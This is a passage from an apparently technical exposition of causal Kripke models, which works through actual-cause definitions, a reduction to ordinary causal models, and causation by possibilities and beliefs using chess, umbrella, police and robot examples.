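The chess model has three endogenous variables. The variable p means that the king is in check, q that the king and the knight are the only pieces that can move, and r that the player has to move the knight. Each has a value at every world, so we index it by world. For example, (p, w₁) is p at w₁. The model has nine of these world-indexed variables, each with its own value and equation.

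Giving each world its own equations is useful when someone is unsure how things work. An investigator who doesn't know whether a forest was wet when it caught fire can use FF = L ∨ MD at a world with dry wood and FF = L ∧ MD at one with wet wood, without the extra exogenous variable that Halpern needed.

In the chess model, p and q copy exogenous variables at each world, and the equation for r is the same everywhere:

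r = ¬p ∧ q ∧ □p

The player has to move the knight if her king is not in check, nothing but the king and knight can move, and every king move leads into check. At w₀, □p is true when p is true at both w₁ and w₂, so the equation there amounts to

(r, w₀) = ¬(p, w₀) ∧ (q, w₀) ∧ (p, w₁) ∧ (p, w₂)

One variable is a parent of another if changing only the first variable's value can change the value given by the second's equation. So (p, w₁) is a parent of (r, w₀), although they belong to different worlds. The 2023 paper reverses this definition for causal Kripke models but states it correctly for ordinary models.

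Ding and colleagues considered only models without cycles of dependence. R may contain loops, because the restriction applies only to the equations. In Nora's basement, for example, the grey rainy world and the grey dry world are accessible from each other, but an equation by which she takes a raincoat if ◇rain is true creates no cycle, because the rain doesn't depend on her raincoat. But suppose two worlds are accessible only from each other, and a variable g has the equation g = ◇g at both. Then g at each world takes its value from g at the other, and the equations have two solutions, g = 0 at both worlds and g = 1 at both.

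A context u assigns a value to every exogenous variable at every world. One context therefore describes all the worlds at once, whereas each possibility in an epistemic state was a context by itself. In the chess example, the context gives this solution:

| World | p (in check) | q (only king and knight can move) | r (has to move the knight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀, current position | 0 | 1 | 1 |
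| w₁, after one king move | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w₂, after the other king move | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An intervention replaces the equations of one or more world-indexed variables. For example, [(p, w₁)←0] makes the first king move safe and does not change p at w₀ or w₂. This makes □p false at w₀, so (r, w₀) becomes 0 and the player no longer has to move the knight.

As a side effect, the same intervention changes (r, w₁) to 1. The king is no longer in check at w₁, and □p is vacuously true there because the model contains no moves from w₁. So at w₁ the player "has to move the knight" even though it is her opponent's turn. This is harmless here because nothing depends on (r, w₁). If something did, the modeller could set r to 0 at w₁ and w₂, much as Ding and colleagues gave the future worlds in their police example their own equations.

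### Why the language names worlds

We write (M, u, w) ⊨ φ when φ is true at world w of model M in context u. The language has two kinds of basic statement. The truth of p = 1 depends on the world where we evaluate it, so it is false at w₀ and true at w₁. The statement (p, w₁) = 1 specifies its world and is true at all three worlds. Boxes and diamonds work as before, and [Y←y]φ is true at w if φ is true at w after we set Y to y.

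The modal language is hybrid, meaning that it has names for worlds, and interventions can use only variables with a named world. Ding and colleagues chose this design to stay close to Halpern's framework, in which a cause is always a setting of variables, and modal statements are not settings. To undo □p at w₀, we could make p false at w₁, at w₂ or at both, and the formula ¬□p does not specify which. These changes have the same effect on r, but they may differ in their other effects. The diamond raises a related difficulty, since ◇p means that p holds at one accessible world or another, and Halpern and Pearl did not allow "or" in a cause.

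Names also fix how far an intervention reaches, which matters for sufficient causes. Ding and colleagues restricted condition SC3 to nearby contexts by making each context a world and letting R link a context to those that the modeller considers nearby. Take again the lightning that strikes dry wood when nobody drops a match, and suppose that the nearby contexts are the four with dry wood. The condition is then

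(M, u, w) ⊨ □[L←1 at every world](FF = 1)

This is true because lightning is enough to burn dry wood. Setting L to 1 only at the actual world would change nothing, since lightning has already struck there, and the forest would still be standing in the nearby context with neither lightning nor a match. So the intervention has to include (L, v) for every world v. The modeller can use the relation to record which contexts are nearby, but she still has to judge which ones are.

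### The three definitions at a world

Let φ be an outcome judged at a world w. Since φ may contain boxes and diamonds, we can also ask why something was certain or possible. The candidate cause Y = y assigns values to one or more world-indexed variables, which can come from any worlds in the model. We write N for the variables in the contingency, because W now stands for the worlds, and n* and z* for the actual values of variables, each at its own world.

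AC1: φ is true at w, and every variable in Y has its value in y at its own world.

For the original and updated definitions, the modeller divides all the world-indexed endogenous variables into Z, which includes Y, and N. She then looks for other values y′ for Y and values n for N such that

AC2(a): (M, u, w) ⊨ [Y←y′, N←n]¬φ

The original definition adds

AC2(b): (M, u, w) ⊨ [Y←y, N←n, Z′←z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z

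and the updated definition adds the stronger condition

AC2(bᵘ): (M, u, w) ⊨ [Y←y, N′←n, Z′←z*]φ for every subset N′ of N and every subset Z′ of Z

The modified definition replaces all of these with one condition, in which N can be any set of variables held at their actual values:

AC2(aᵐ): (M, u, w) ⊨ [Y←y′, N←n*]¬φ for some N and some y′

AC3, which removes unnecessary events from a cause, stays the same.

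The wording hardly differs from the ordinary definitions, but AC1 no longer guarantees that an "actual" cause happened in the actual world. Here (p, w₁) = 1 satisfies AC1 because the king is in check at w₁, a position that will never occur on the board. That seems harmless in this example, because "the king would be in check on that square" is true of the current position, and a player would naturally give it as a reason for moving the knight.

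The choice of w matters because the outcome may hold at only some worlds. At w₁ and w₂, r = 1 is false, so it has no causes there.

### The causes of having to move the knight

To find every cause of r = 1 at w₀, we can go through the nine variables. Four of them appear in the equation for (r, w₀), and changing any one of these makes r false:

| Intervention | What it means | r at w₀ |
|---|---|---|
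| [(p, w₀)←1] | the king is already in check | 0 |
| [(q, w₀)←0] | some other piece can move | 0 |
| [(p, w₁)←0] | the first king move is safe | 0 |
| [(p, w₂)←0] | the second king move is safe | 0 |

So (p, w₀) = 0, (q, w₀) = 1, (p, w₁) = 1 and (p, w₂) = 1 are all but-for causes, and causes under all three definitions. Ding and colleagues gave the same four. The only other cause is (r, w₀) = 1, which is trivially a cause of itself. The values of q and r at w₁ and w₂ do not affect (r, w₀) under any contingency. A combination of events could make a difference only if it included (r, w₀) or one of the four causes above, and AC3 rules out any such combination because each of those is already a cause by itself.

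The first cause on the list is doubtful under the rules of chess. A player whose king is in check and has nowhere to go must still move the knight if it can capture the attacker or block the check, so not being in check now is hardly a reason why she has to move the knight. It counts as a cause only because the equation contains ¬p. That condition belongs in a definition of stalemate, where a player who is not in check and has no legal move gets a draw instead of losing. If we drop ¬p from the equation, the first cause disappears and the other three remain.

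The model also omits the bishop that Ding and colleagues mentioned when they introduced the example. They supposed that it covers one of the squares, and thought it reasonable to call this a cause of the player's having to move the knight. But in their model, exogenous variables determine whether the king is in check at w₁. We can add the bishop with an endogenous variable b, which is 1 at w₀ if the bishop covers the first square, and the equation (p, w₁) = (b, w₀). If the bishop were not covering the square, p would be false at w₁, so □p would be false at w₀ and the player would not have to move the knight. Therefore (b, w₀) = 1 is a but-for cause. Its influence runs from the current position to a possible one and back, which an equation confined to one world could not represent.

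### Two pieces attacking one square

The three definitions give the same answer in the basic chess model because every cause there is a but-for cause. To separate the modified definition from the other two, Ding and colleagues let two enemy pieces attack the same square. Let a mean that the enemy queen attacks the player's king and k that the enemy king does. The equation for r becomes

r = ¬(a ∨ k) ∧ q ∧ □(a ∨ k)

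The printed equation lacks the box, but the explanation beside it, that every possible king move leads to check, requires one. At w₀ neither piece attacks the king, and q = 1. At w₁ both attack it. At w₂ only the enemy king does. The player again has to move the knight, for these reasons:

| Event | Original and updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| (a, w₀) = 0 | cause | cause |
| (k, w₀) = 0 | cause | cause |
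| (q, w₀) = 1 | cause | cause |
| (k, w₂) = 1 | cause | cause |
| (a, w₁) = 1 | cause | part of a cause |
| (k, w₁) = 1 | cause | part of a cause |

Only the last two rows differ. If the queen did not attack the first square, the enemy king still would, and the player would still have to move the knight. The original and updated definitions allow the contingency (k, w₁) = 0, in which the need to move the knight depends on the queen's attack. The modified definition lets us hold (k, w₁) only at its actual value, 1. We then have to change both attacks to make the square safe, so the cause is the conjunction (a, w₁) = 1 ∧ (k, w₁) = 1.

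This has the same structure as the forest fire that either the lightning or the match is enough to start. Attacks on different squares resemble the fire that needs both, because □ requires the king to be in check at every accessible world. If the enemy queen covered one square and the enemy king the other, each attack would be a cause by itself. So under the modified definition, whether two facts are separate causes or parts of one cause can depend on whether they belong to the same world.

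Ding and colleagues remarked that a similar example separates the original definition from the updated one, but did not give it. The operator ◇ makes one easy to construct. Suppose a player can take the enemy queen with her rook or her knight, but the rook is shielding her own king, so moving it would be illegal. Let w₁ be the position after the rook takes the queen and w₂ the position after the knight does. Let t mean that the queen has been taken, s that the player's own king is safe, and v that the player can legally take the queen, with v = ◇(t ∧ s). At w₁, t = 1 and s = 0, while at w₂ both are 1. So v = 1 at w₀, because the knight can take the queen and leave the king safe.

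At w₀ the equation amounts to

(v, w₀) = ((t, w₁) ∧ (s, w₁)) ∨ ((t, w₂) ∧ (s, w₂))

As in the loaded gun example, the rook's capture is like loading the gun that nobody fired, and the knight's legal capture is like the shot that killed the prisoner. Under the original definition, (t, w₁) = 1 is a cause of v = 1 at w₀, with the contingency that the rook's move is safe and the knight's is not. This verdict is clearly wrong, because an illegal move does not help make a legal one available. Under the updated definition, (t, w₁) = 1 is not a cause, because if we impose only the half of the contingency that makes the knight's move unsafe, the player can't legally take the queen. Under the modified definition, the rook's capture is not part of any cause, since the only facts that matter are (t, w₂) = 1 and (s, w₂) = 1, and each is sufficient by itself.

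### Reduction to an ordinary causal model

A causal Kripke model with finitely many worlds and a fixed accessibility relation is an ordinary causal model written in another notation, as the following derivation shows. The parallels with the forest fire and the loaded gun are therefore exact.

Given a causal Kripke model M, let M* be the ordinary causal model whose variables are the world-indexed variables of M and whose equations are the same. For the first chess example, M* has nine endogenous variables and six exogenous ones. M* has no worlds, so we also have to translate formulas that contain boxes. For each world w, let φʷ be the translation of φ as judged at w:

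- (X = x)ʷ is (X, w) = x.
- ((X, v) = x)ʷ is (X, v) = x, whichever world w is.
- (¬φ)ʷ is ¬(φʷ), and (φ ∧ ψ)ʷ is φʷ ∧ ψʷ.
- (□φ)ʷ is the conjunction of φᵛ for all the worlds v accessible from w.
- ([Y←y]φ)ʷ is [Y←y](φʷ).

Since ◇φ means ¬□¬φ, it translates to the disjunction of φᵛ over the same worlds. If no world is accessible, the empty conjunction is true and the empty disjunction is false, which agrees with the modal clauses. Nested operators are translated one at a time. In Nora's case, □◇rain at the grey dry world becomes a conjunction of two disjunctions, one for each world she cannot rule out. Both disjunctions are "it rains at w₁ or it rains at w₂", so the whole formula reduces to that.

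The claim is that (M, u, w) ⊨ φ exactly when (M*, u) ⊨ φʷ. We can prove it by working up from short formulas to long ones:

- For basic statements it holds because M and M* have the same equations and therefore the same solution.
- For "not" and "and" it follows at once from the shorter formulas.
- For □ it holds because the translation just lists the worlds that the definition of □ tells us to check.
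- For interventions it holds because [Y←y] replaces the same equations in M and in M* and leaves R alone, so the altered models still correspond.

The last step would fail if an intervention could change which worlds are accessible. The third step works only if W is finite, because formulas have finite length.

Every clause of AC1, AC2 and AC3 is a claim of this kind about the same set of variables. So under each of the three definitions, Y = y is a cause of φ at w in M exactly when it is a cause of φʷ in M*. Theorems about causes in ordinary models therefore apply to causal Kripke models without new proofs.

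One of these is the inclusion theorem that Halpern proved and later extended in his book. So when an outcome is judged at a world, the original definition still gives the most causes and the modified one the fewest, if we count parts of causes. Ding and colleagues proved this directly by repeating Halpern's argument with world-indexed variables. They used something close to the reduction in the proof that their axioms are complete, where they treated (X, w) and (X, w′) as distinct ordinary variables.

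The reduction also extends the known facts about but-for causes, which Ding and colleagues left to future work. Any but-for cause at a world is a cause there under all three definitions. Under the original definition, causes are always single events, so no cause can combine facts from two worlds. Under the modified definition, checking whether a single event is a cause remains NP-complete. The problem is at least as hard as before because an ordinary model is a causal Kripke model with one world. It is still in NP because, given a proposal for what to freeze, a computer can solve the equations and evaluate φ at every world in polynomial time. Degrees of responsibility carry over too, so the queen's attack on the shared square has responsibility 1/2 for the player's having to move the knight.

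### What the modal form adds

The modal form is useful even though M* gives the same verdicts and a modeller could write out the conjunctions instead of using worlds. The equation r = ¬p ∧ q ∧ □p applies to any position, whether the king has two moves or eight, whereas its translation has to change whenever the set of moves does. M* also does not record that (p, w₁) and (p, w₂) are both about the king being in check, or that w₁ is one move away from w₀. We need that information to put a causal claim inside a box or a diamond, as in "the player knows that the bishop caused this", and to state general rules of reasoning that hold in every model.

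For knowledge, the modal form has a further advantage over an ordinary variable. Suppose that R is reflexive, so that an agent can know only what is true. If a model has an ordinary endogenous variable for "Nora knows that it is raining", an intervention can set it to 1 while the variable for rain stays at 0, which makes no sense. If we write □rain instead, the worlds the box ranges over include the actual one, so any intervention that stops the rain there also makes □rain false. No intervention acts on □rain directly. Modellers therefore no longer have to rule out these mismatches between belief variables and epistemic states by hand.

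Representing uncertainty is one of several uses of the accessibility relation R. In the chess example, nobody is uncertain, since both players can see the whole board and the worlds are positions that a move would produce. *From Type to Token*, the paper that calls for a theory built up from individuals, is therefore too narrow when it describes causal Kripke models as the right tool for someone who is uncertain about which causal model applies. When R does represent uncertainty, it records only whether a situation is possible, not how likely it is. Ding, Manoorkar and colleagues (2025) later added probabilities in *Probabilistic Causal Kripke Models*.

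A more serious limit is that R itself cannot be a cause. Suppose a third square next to the king would be safe, but the player's own pawn is standing on it. The pawn seems as much a cause of her having to move the knight as the enemy bishop does. In the model, though, the pawn only makes w₃, the position with the king on that square, inaccessible from w₀, and no variable represents this. Ding and colleagues acknowledged that the cause of an event is often intuitively the accessibility of some world, and left interventions on R to future work.

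A modeller can get around this by adding endogenous variables A₁, A₂ and A₃ at w₀, where Aᵢ is 1 if the king can step to the square corresponding to wᵢ. The modeller then replaces □p in the equation for (r, w₀) with "for each i, Aᵢ = 0 or (p, wᵢ) = 1". The actual values are A₃ = 0, because of the pawn, and (p, w₃) = 0, because the square is safe. Setting A₃ to 1 gives the king a safe move, and the player no longer has to move the knight, so A₃ = 0 is a but-for cause. Adding such variables for every pair of worlds takes n² extra variables for n worlds, and the box then no longer stands for a fixed conjunction.

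## When is a possibility or a state of knowledge itself a cause?

Alice packed her umbrella because it might rain, and John stayed in Amsterdam because he was sure that Inspector Bob was in Brussels. The first reason is a possibility (◇p) and the second is a certainty (□p). Neither can be a cause under the existing definitions, which require a cause to be a setting of variables. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed two rules for using the variables of the accessible worlds to determine whether a possibility or a certainty is a cause.

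### Alice's umbrella

Let p mean that it rains in London, r that Alice is in London, and q that she packs an umbrella. From the current world w₀ she can see three possible futures:

| World | p (rain in London) | r (Alice in London) |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | 0 |
| w₃ | 1 | 1 |

She packs the umbrella if it may rain while she is there, so q = ◇(p ∧ r). At w₀ this amounts to

(q, w₀) = ((p, w₁) ∧ (r, w₁)) ∨ ((p, w₂) ∧ (r, w₂)) ∨ ((p, w₃) ∧ (r, w₃))

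Only w₃ makes the right-hand side true. If w₃ had been dry, or if Alice had been elsewhere in w₃, she would not have packed the umbrella. So (p, w₃) = 1 and (r, w₃) = 1 are but-for causes, and therefore causes under all three definitions. The model does not mark any future as the real one, so both are still causes even if London turns out dry.

The original definition also accepts two causes that make no sense, because the formula contains the structure of the loaded-gun example. One is the rain at w₂, where Alice is away, under the contingency that she is in London at w₂ and w₃ is dry. The other is her being in London at w₁, where it is dry. The updated definition rejects both. For the rain at w₂, it also requires that Alice pack when w₃ is dry and nothing else is changed, and she doesn't. The modified definition rejects them too, since it allows w₃ to be changed only if w₃ is part of the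 proposed cause.

### The possibility of rain

Under the first rule, the possibility of X = x is a cause of an outcome at w if the conjunction of (X, w′) = x, taken over every accessible world w′ where X = x is true, is a cause of that outcome under the modified definition.

Suppose Alice is sure to be in London, so we can drop r and write q = ◇p. It rains at w₂ and w₃. If only one of these worlds had been dry, she would still have packed because of the other, but if both had been dry she would not have. So (p, w₂) = 1 ∧ (p, w₃) = 1 is a cause under the modified definition and, by the rule, so is the possibility of rain. Under the original and updated definitions, the rain at each world is instead a separate cause. That fits Alice's account less well, since she has one reason for packing, not two.

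Ding and colleagues chose the modified definition because Halpern had suggested reading its conjunctive causes as disjunctive ones. On that reading, the cause is that it rains at w₂ or at w₃, which is what ◇p means here. Halpern and Pearl's reason for excluding "or" from causes does not apply in this case, because even someone who knew everything about Alice's state of mind would not find that one future rather than the other made her pack. In *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, Günther (2025) accepted Sartorio's argument that disjunctive causes exist, and extended both the semantics of causal models and the definition of causation to cover them. An approach like his might allow a possibility to be a cause without first representing it as a conjunction.

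Ding and colleagues applied the rule only to the simpler model. In the fuller one, where q = ◇(p ∧ r), it gives the wrong result. It rains at w₂ and w₃, so the candidate cause is again the conjunction of rain at w₂ and rain at w₃. Making both worlds dry would stop Alice from packing, but so would making only w₃ dry. The conjunction therefore fails AC3, and the possibility of rain is not a cause. The same calculation with w₁ and w₃ shows that the possibility of her being in London is not a cause either. In general, the rule makes the possibility of rain a cause of her packing only if Alice is in London in every future in which it rains there.

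This verdict depends on w₂, which has no influence on whether Alice packs. If we delete w₂, the rule makes the possibility of rain a cause again. Why Alice packed should not depend on whether she also thought London might have rain without her. This problem remains even if we defend the verdict by saying that Alice packed because it might rain while she was there, not because it might rain in London at all. The rule does fit that explanation, since if we add a variable g = p ∧ r, which is 1 only at w₃, the possibility of g is a cause.

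### The certainty of check

The second rule is that the certainty of X = x is a cause if (X, w′) = x is a cause by itself, under the modified definition, for every accessible world w′. In the basic chess example, check after each king move is a but-for cause of the player having to move the knight, so the certainty of check is a cause. The rule also has to require at least one accessible world. Otherwise, at a world with none, such as the position after a king move, there would be nothing to test, and every certainty would be a cause of everything.

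The two rules differ because removing the possibility of rain takes one definite change, making every accessible world dry, while the certainty of rain can be removed by making any one of those worlds dry. Since several changes would remove the certainty, its rule requires that each of them make a difference. An axiom for disjunctive interventions by the philosopher R. A. Briggs has a similar effect. Under it, "if A or A′ were so, B would be" holds exactly when B would follow from A, from A′ and from both together. Halpern and Pass found it unclear why this should be the right account of "or", but such a requirement seems reasonable for certainty.

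Suppose now that p is true at exactly two accessible worlds, which are all there are. An agent might do q because p is possible or because p is certain, and the rules tell these cases apart:

| | q = ◇p | q = □p |
|---|---|---|
| p at one world, original and updated | cause | cause |
| p at one world, modified | part of a cause | cause |
| Possibility of p, by the first rule | cause | no |
| Certainty of p, by the second rule | no | cause |

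This is a better argument for using the modified definition than the one about disjunctions. The older definitions give the same causes in both columns, as they did for the two forest fires, so no rule based only on those causes could distinguish the two agents.

It also shows why we can't repair the first rule by dropping AC3. Without AC3, the possibility of p would become a cause in the second column too, since making p false everywhere prevents q. A more careful repair is to discard every (X, w′) = x that is not part of any cause of the outcome, and then ask whether the conjunction of the rest is a cause. For the umbrella, this leaves only the rain at w₃, so the possibility of rain is now a cause. For q = □p, it discards nothing, so the possibility of p is still not a cause.

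### John's belief about Bob

In the police example, let p mean that Inspector Bob is in Brussels, q that Inspector Alice is in Amsterdam, r that John takes the train to Brussels, and s that Alice catches him in Amsterdam. John considers two future worlds, w₁ and w₂, and Bob is in Brussels at both. The equations at the actual world w₀ are r = ¬□p and s = q ∧ ¬r. Substituting one into the other gives

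(s, w₀) = (q, w₀) ∧ (p, w₁) ∧ (p, w₂)

All three facts on the right are but-for causes, so by the second rule John's certainty that Bob is in Brussels is a cause of his arrest.

Bob's actual whereabouts, (p, w₀), do not appear in the formula. Since w₀ is not accessible from itself, □p means that John believes p, not that he knows it, and a false rumour would have led to the same arrest. Making the relation reflexive would turn □p into knowledge, but the model would then get John's behaviour wrong. If Bob had secretly stayed at home while John remained convinced that he had left, □p would be false and John would take the train, although nothing had changed from his point of view. Reflexivity is right for deciding what people know, but in an explanation of what they do it lets facts affect their decisions without any information reaching them.

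Ding and colleagues added that if John knows that Bob is in Brussels exactly when Bob is there, then Bob's presence in Brussels is also a cause. Their equations don't include this assumption, but we can add it with (p, w₁) = (p, w₀) and (p, w₂) = (p, w₀), which make John's beliefs about the future match the facts. Had Bob not been in Brussels, John would have taken the train and Alice would have missed him. Bob's trip is then a but-for cause of an arrest in another city, entirely through its effect on John's beliefs.

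### The lost ticket

The verdicts come apart when John has a second reason to stay. Let o mean that he has lost his ticket, and suppose that he takes the train only if he has the ticket and thinks that Bob may be elsewhere, so r = ¬(□p ∨ o). Then

(s, w₀) = (q, w₀) ∧ (((p, w₁) ∧ (p, w₂)) ∨ (o, w₀))

Alice's presence in Amsterdam and John's failure to take the train are but-for causes throughout, so we can set them aside. In both of the following situations John has lost his ticket.

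| John's state of mind | Event | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that Bob is in Brussels | (p, w₁) = 1 | cause | cause | part |
| | (p, w₂) = 1 | cause | cause | part |
| | (o, w₀) = 1 | cause | cause | part |
| Unsure: Bob is there at w₁ but not at w₂ | (p, w₁) = 1 | cause | no | no |
| | (o, w₀) = 1 | cause | cause | cause |

When John is sure, Ding and colleagues list Bob's presence at w₁, his presence at w₂ and the lost ticket as causes under all three definitions. This is correct for the original and updated definitions but not for the modified one. The first two let us test Bob's presence at w₁, for example, by supposing that John still had his ticket. He then stays only because Bob is in Brussels at both worlds. The modified definition does not allow that supposition. If the ticket is still lost, John stays in Amsterdam whatever he believes, and if his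 belief is unchanged, he stays with or without the ticket. To get him onto the train, we have to change both the ticket and one of the two worlds. So the causes are (p, w₁) = 1 ∧ (o, w₀) = 1 and (p, w₂) = 1 ∧ (o, w₀) = 1, and each of the three events is only part of a cause.

By the second rule, then, John's certainty is no longer a cause of his arrest. The modified definition is known to behave this way when two sufficient reasons are present, and anyone who accepts that lightning is "part of a cause" of a forest fire can accept it here. But we should not loosen the rule so that a certainty counts as a cause whenever each of its instances is part of a cause. In the model q = ◇p, when it rains in both of the futures that Alice considers, the rain in each is part of a cause. The loosened rule would then make her certainty of rain a cause of her packing, although she would have packed even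 if she had thought rain merely possible.

When John is unsure, Ding and colleagues name the lost ticket as the only cause under all three definitions. This is right for the updated and modified ones. But the formula now has exactly the form of the loaded gun. Bob's presence at w₁ is the gun that A loaded, his absence at w₂ is B's failure to shoot, and the lost ticket is C's shot. The original definition therefore makes Bob's presence at w₁ a cause, under the contingency that Bob is also in Brussels at w₂ and that John has his ticket:

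- With Bob elsewhere at w₁, John takes the train and Alice doesn't catch him, so AC2(a) holds.
- With Bob in Brussels at w₁, John is sure and stays. Restoring other variables to their actual values doesn't change this, so AC2(b) holds.

The updated definition also requires checking the contingency in which John has his ticket and nothing else differs. He then takes the train, because Bob is not in Brussels at w₂, so AC2(bᵘ) fails.

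Ding and colleagues concluded from this second situation that John's knowledge about Bob matters and Bob's presence alone does not. This conclusion still holds after the correction, because (p, w₀) is not a cause under any of the definitions. But the original definition implies that half of a conviction John never held helped to cause his arrest, which is a good reason not to use that definition for beliefs.

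### Changing an imagined world

All these verdicts rest on interventions at worlds that may never be actual, and what such an intervention means depends on the accessibility relation. In the police example, setting (p, w₁) to 0 leaves Bob where he is but changes one of the futures John considers possible, so it represents a case in which John thinks Bob may be elsewhere. In the chess example, the same operation changes a position on the board but not anyone's beliefs.

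The traveller who knows only that she is at B, C or D is an intermediate case. Let e mean that her village lies east of where she stands, and suppose that she walks east if □e is true. The three worlds are all accessible from one another, and e is true at each. If she is really at B, then e at the world where she is at C is a but-for cause of her walking east. Setting e to 0 there is an ordinary counterfactual about a place where she is not. It supposes that the village is moved so that it is no longer east of C, and that she knows the map.

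Intervening on a single world is awkward when more than one person considers that world possible. Suppose John's brother also considers w₁ and w₂ possible and is equally sure about Bob. Changing w₁ makes both of them unsure, so no intervention in the model makes John doubt while his brother stays convinced. To allow for that, the modeller has to give each of them his own copies of the worlds.

In *Thinking About Causation*, Barbero, Schulz and colleagues (2020) added to a causal model the set of value assignments that an agent considers possible, and defined an intervention as changing all of them at once, so it can't change only one imagined world. In their example, Billie sees a button but doesn't know whether the circuit behind it is closed, and a sprinkler runs only if the circuit is closed and somebody pushes the button. An intervention that pushes the button pushes it in both situations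 she considers possible, so she knows about the push. They thought this suited an agent reasoning about her own counterfactuals, but conceded that it was less plausible for reasoning about what other people know. In a causal Kripke model, we can set the button at every world to represent a push that Billie knows about, or only at the actual world to represent one that she doesn't.

### Changing which worlds are accessible

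A second way to change a belief is to change which worlds the agent considers. The two ways have different side effects. Suppose we want Alice to believe that London will stay dry. We can make w₂ and w₃ dry, or we can remove them from the futures she considers. Either way, she leaves the umbrella at home. But if we make them dry, she still doesn't know whether she will be in London, because she is away at w₂. If we remove them, only w₁ remains, and she is now sure she will be there. If she books a hotel as soon as she is sure of going, only the second change makes her book one.

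This is again the difference between an intervention and an observation, because Alice infers something about her trip when she learns that it will stay dry. Most changes of belief come from learning, so we often want to model the effect of an observation. The 2023 version of causal Kripke models covers only interventions, because it keeps the accessibility relation fixed.

Interventions on the relation would be harder to define than interventions on equations. Overriding any single equation still leaves a causal model, but overriding a single link can leave a relation that doesn't represent anyone's knowledge. When Nora in her basement learns that it is dry, the link from the grey dry world to the grey rainy one disappears. If indistinguishability runs both ways, the link back has to disappear too. An intervention that cut the link from a world to itself could leave her knowing something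 false. So a theory of such interventions would have to specify which links change together, as well as which variables can change them.

For a particular story, we can use endogenous variables for accessibility, as we did for the pawn in the chess example. Suppose that a tip-off told John where Bob had gone, and that without it he would also have considered a world w₃, at which Bob is not in Brussels. Let T mean that John gets the tip, let A₃ mean that he takes w₃ into account, and write A₃ = ¬T. John stays if Bob is in Brussels at w₁, at w₂ and, if A₃ = 1, at w₃ as well. Without the tip, John would have taken w₃ into account and, since his ticket is safe in this version, would have taken the train. The tip is therefore a but-for cause of his arrest. This seems the most natural description of the case, but we cannot express it in a model in which we can alter only the contents of w₁ and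 w₂.

### A plain variable for the belief

The simplest alternative leaves out the extra worlds. Let b be an ordinary endogenous variable that is 1 if John is sure that Bob is in Brussels, with s = q ∧ (b ∨ o). When his ticket is safe, b = 1 is a but-for cause of his arrest. When he has lost it and is sure, b = 1 and o = 1 are each a cause under the original and updated definitions, and together form one cause under the modified definition. When he has lost it and is unsure, the lost ticket is a but-for cause and b = 0 is not part of any cause under any of the three definitions. The false cause that arose at w₁ under the original definition cannot arise here, because the model no longer splits John's conviction into two parts.

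Researchers who study how people explain each other's behaviour also intervene on the belief itself. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) measures how necessary a belief was for an action by the probability that the agent would have acted differently if an intervention, made when the agent's beliefs last changed, had made it false that the agent held the belief. This is the but-for test applied to a belief instead of an event. The paper combines this measure with the belief's sufficiency and normality to estimate how causally relevant the belief was to the action.

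A plain variable is enough for John, because his action depended only on whether he was sure. It is not enough for the traveller, because the village's position relative to C and D was also a cause of the traveller's choice.

We can combine the two approaches by adding b to the Kripke model with the equation b = □p and letting John's decision depend on b. The worlds then explain John's belief, which explains his action. This also removes the false cause, much as Hitchcock's extra variable did for the loaded gun. If John is unsure, the actual value of b is 0, and the original definition requires Alice to catch him even when we return b to 0. But under the contingency he has his ticket, so with b = 0 he takes the train, and AC2(b) fails.

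However, an intervention can now set b to 1 even though Bob is elsewhere in one of John's futures. Writing □p directly into the equation for r avoids this mismatch. The mismatch is incoherent if b represents what John's information entitles him to conclude. But if b represents the conclusion he acts on, the intervention coherently describes John overlooking a possibility.

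## What is it to know, or to leave open, that one event caused another?

Alice packed her umbrella because of a possibility. It is a different matter to say that rain may have made her train late, or that she knows it did. Those claims concern an ordinary cause, rain that fell on the tracks, and how sure she can be about it. Ding and colleagues expressed such claims by putting a modal operator in front of a causal one. Let cause(Y = y, φ) be true at a world when Y = y is an actual cause of φ there, under whichever of the three definitions we have chosen. Then

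- □cause(Y = y, φ) is true at w when Y = y is a cause of φ at every world accessible from w.
- ◇cause(Y = y, φ) is true at w when Y = y is a cause of φ at one or more of those worlds.

The umbrella model shows that these formulas do not express causation by a possibility. The rain at w₃ is a cause of Alice's packing at w₀, but ◇cause((p, w₃) = 1, q = 1) is false at w₀. The formula would be true only if the rain made her pack in one of the futures she considers. She doesn't pack in any of them, because the model contains no further futures for her to worry about in those futures.

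### A command that may break the robot

Ding and colleagues illustrated ◇cause with a scientific team that controls a robot. When the robot receives a certain command, it will either complete its task or malfunction, and the team doesn't know which. Let p mean that the team sends the command, q that the robot completes the task and r that it malfunctions. The current world is w₀, and w₁ and w₂ are the two ways things may go.

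The equations at w₁ and w₂ look backwards. They use a diamond for the reversed accessibility relation, which is true at a world when the statement holds at some world that leads to it. Since only w₀ leads to w₁ and w₂, the equations amount to (q, w₁) = (p, w₀) and (r, w₂) = (p, w₀). Elsewhere q and r are 0. If the team sends the command, the solution is

| World | q (task completed) | r (malfunction) |
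|---|---|---|
| w₀, now | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | 1 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 |

The command, (p, w₀) = 1, is a but-for cause of the completed task at w₁ and of the malfunction at w₂. So at w₀, ◇cause is true for each outcome and □cause is true for neither. But □cause((p, w₀) = 1, q = 1 ∨ r = 1) is true, because neither outcome would have occurred at either world without the command. The team knows that the command will cause one of the two outcomes.

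In the model, the command may cause a malfunction and may also complete the task. According to Ding and colleagues, a team that never sends a command that may cause a malfunction will not send this one, while a team that sends any command that may complete the task will send it. The model can't help a team choose between these rules if it finds both attractive.

Using ◇cause to make the decision has another problem, which they did not mention. AC1 requires a cause to have happened, and in their model the team has already sent the command. If the team holds it back, the robot doesn't malfunction at w₂, so ◇cause becomes false and the reason for holding back disappears. Written as an equation, the cautious rule is (p, w₀) = ¬◇cause((p, w₀) = 1, r = 1). The right-hand side is 0 if p is 1 at w₀ and 1 if p is 0, so the equation has no solution. The team should instead ask what would happen if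 it sent the command. The formula [(p, w₀)←1]◇cause((p, w₀) = 1, r = 1) is true whether or not the team sends the command, so a rule based on it gives a stable answer.

### Two worlds that differ in an irrelevant fact

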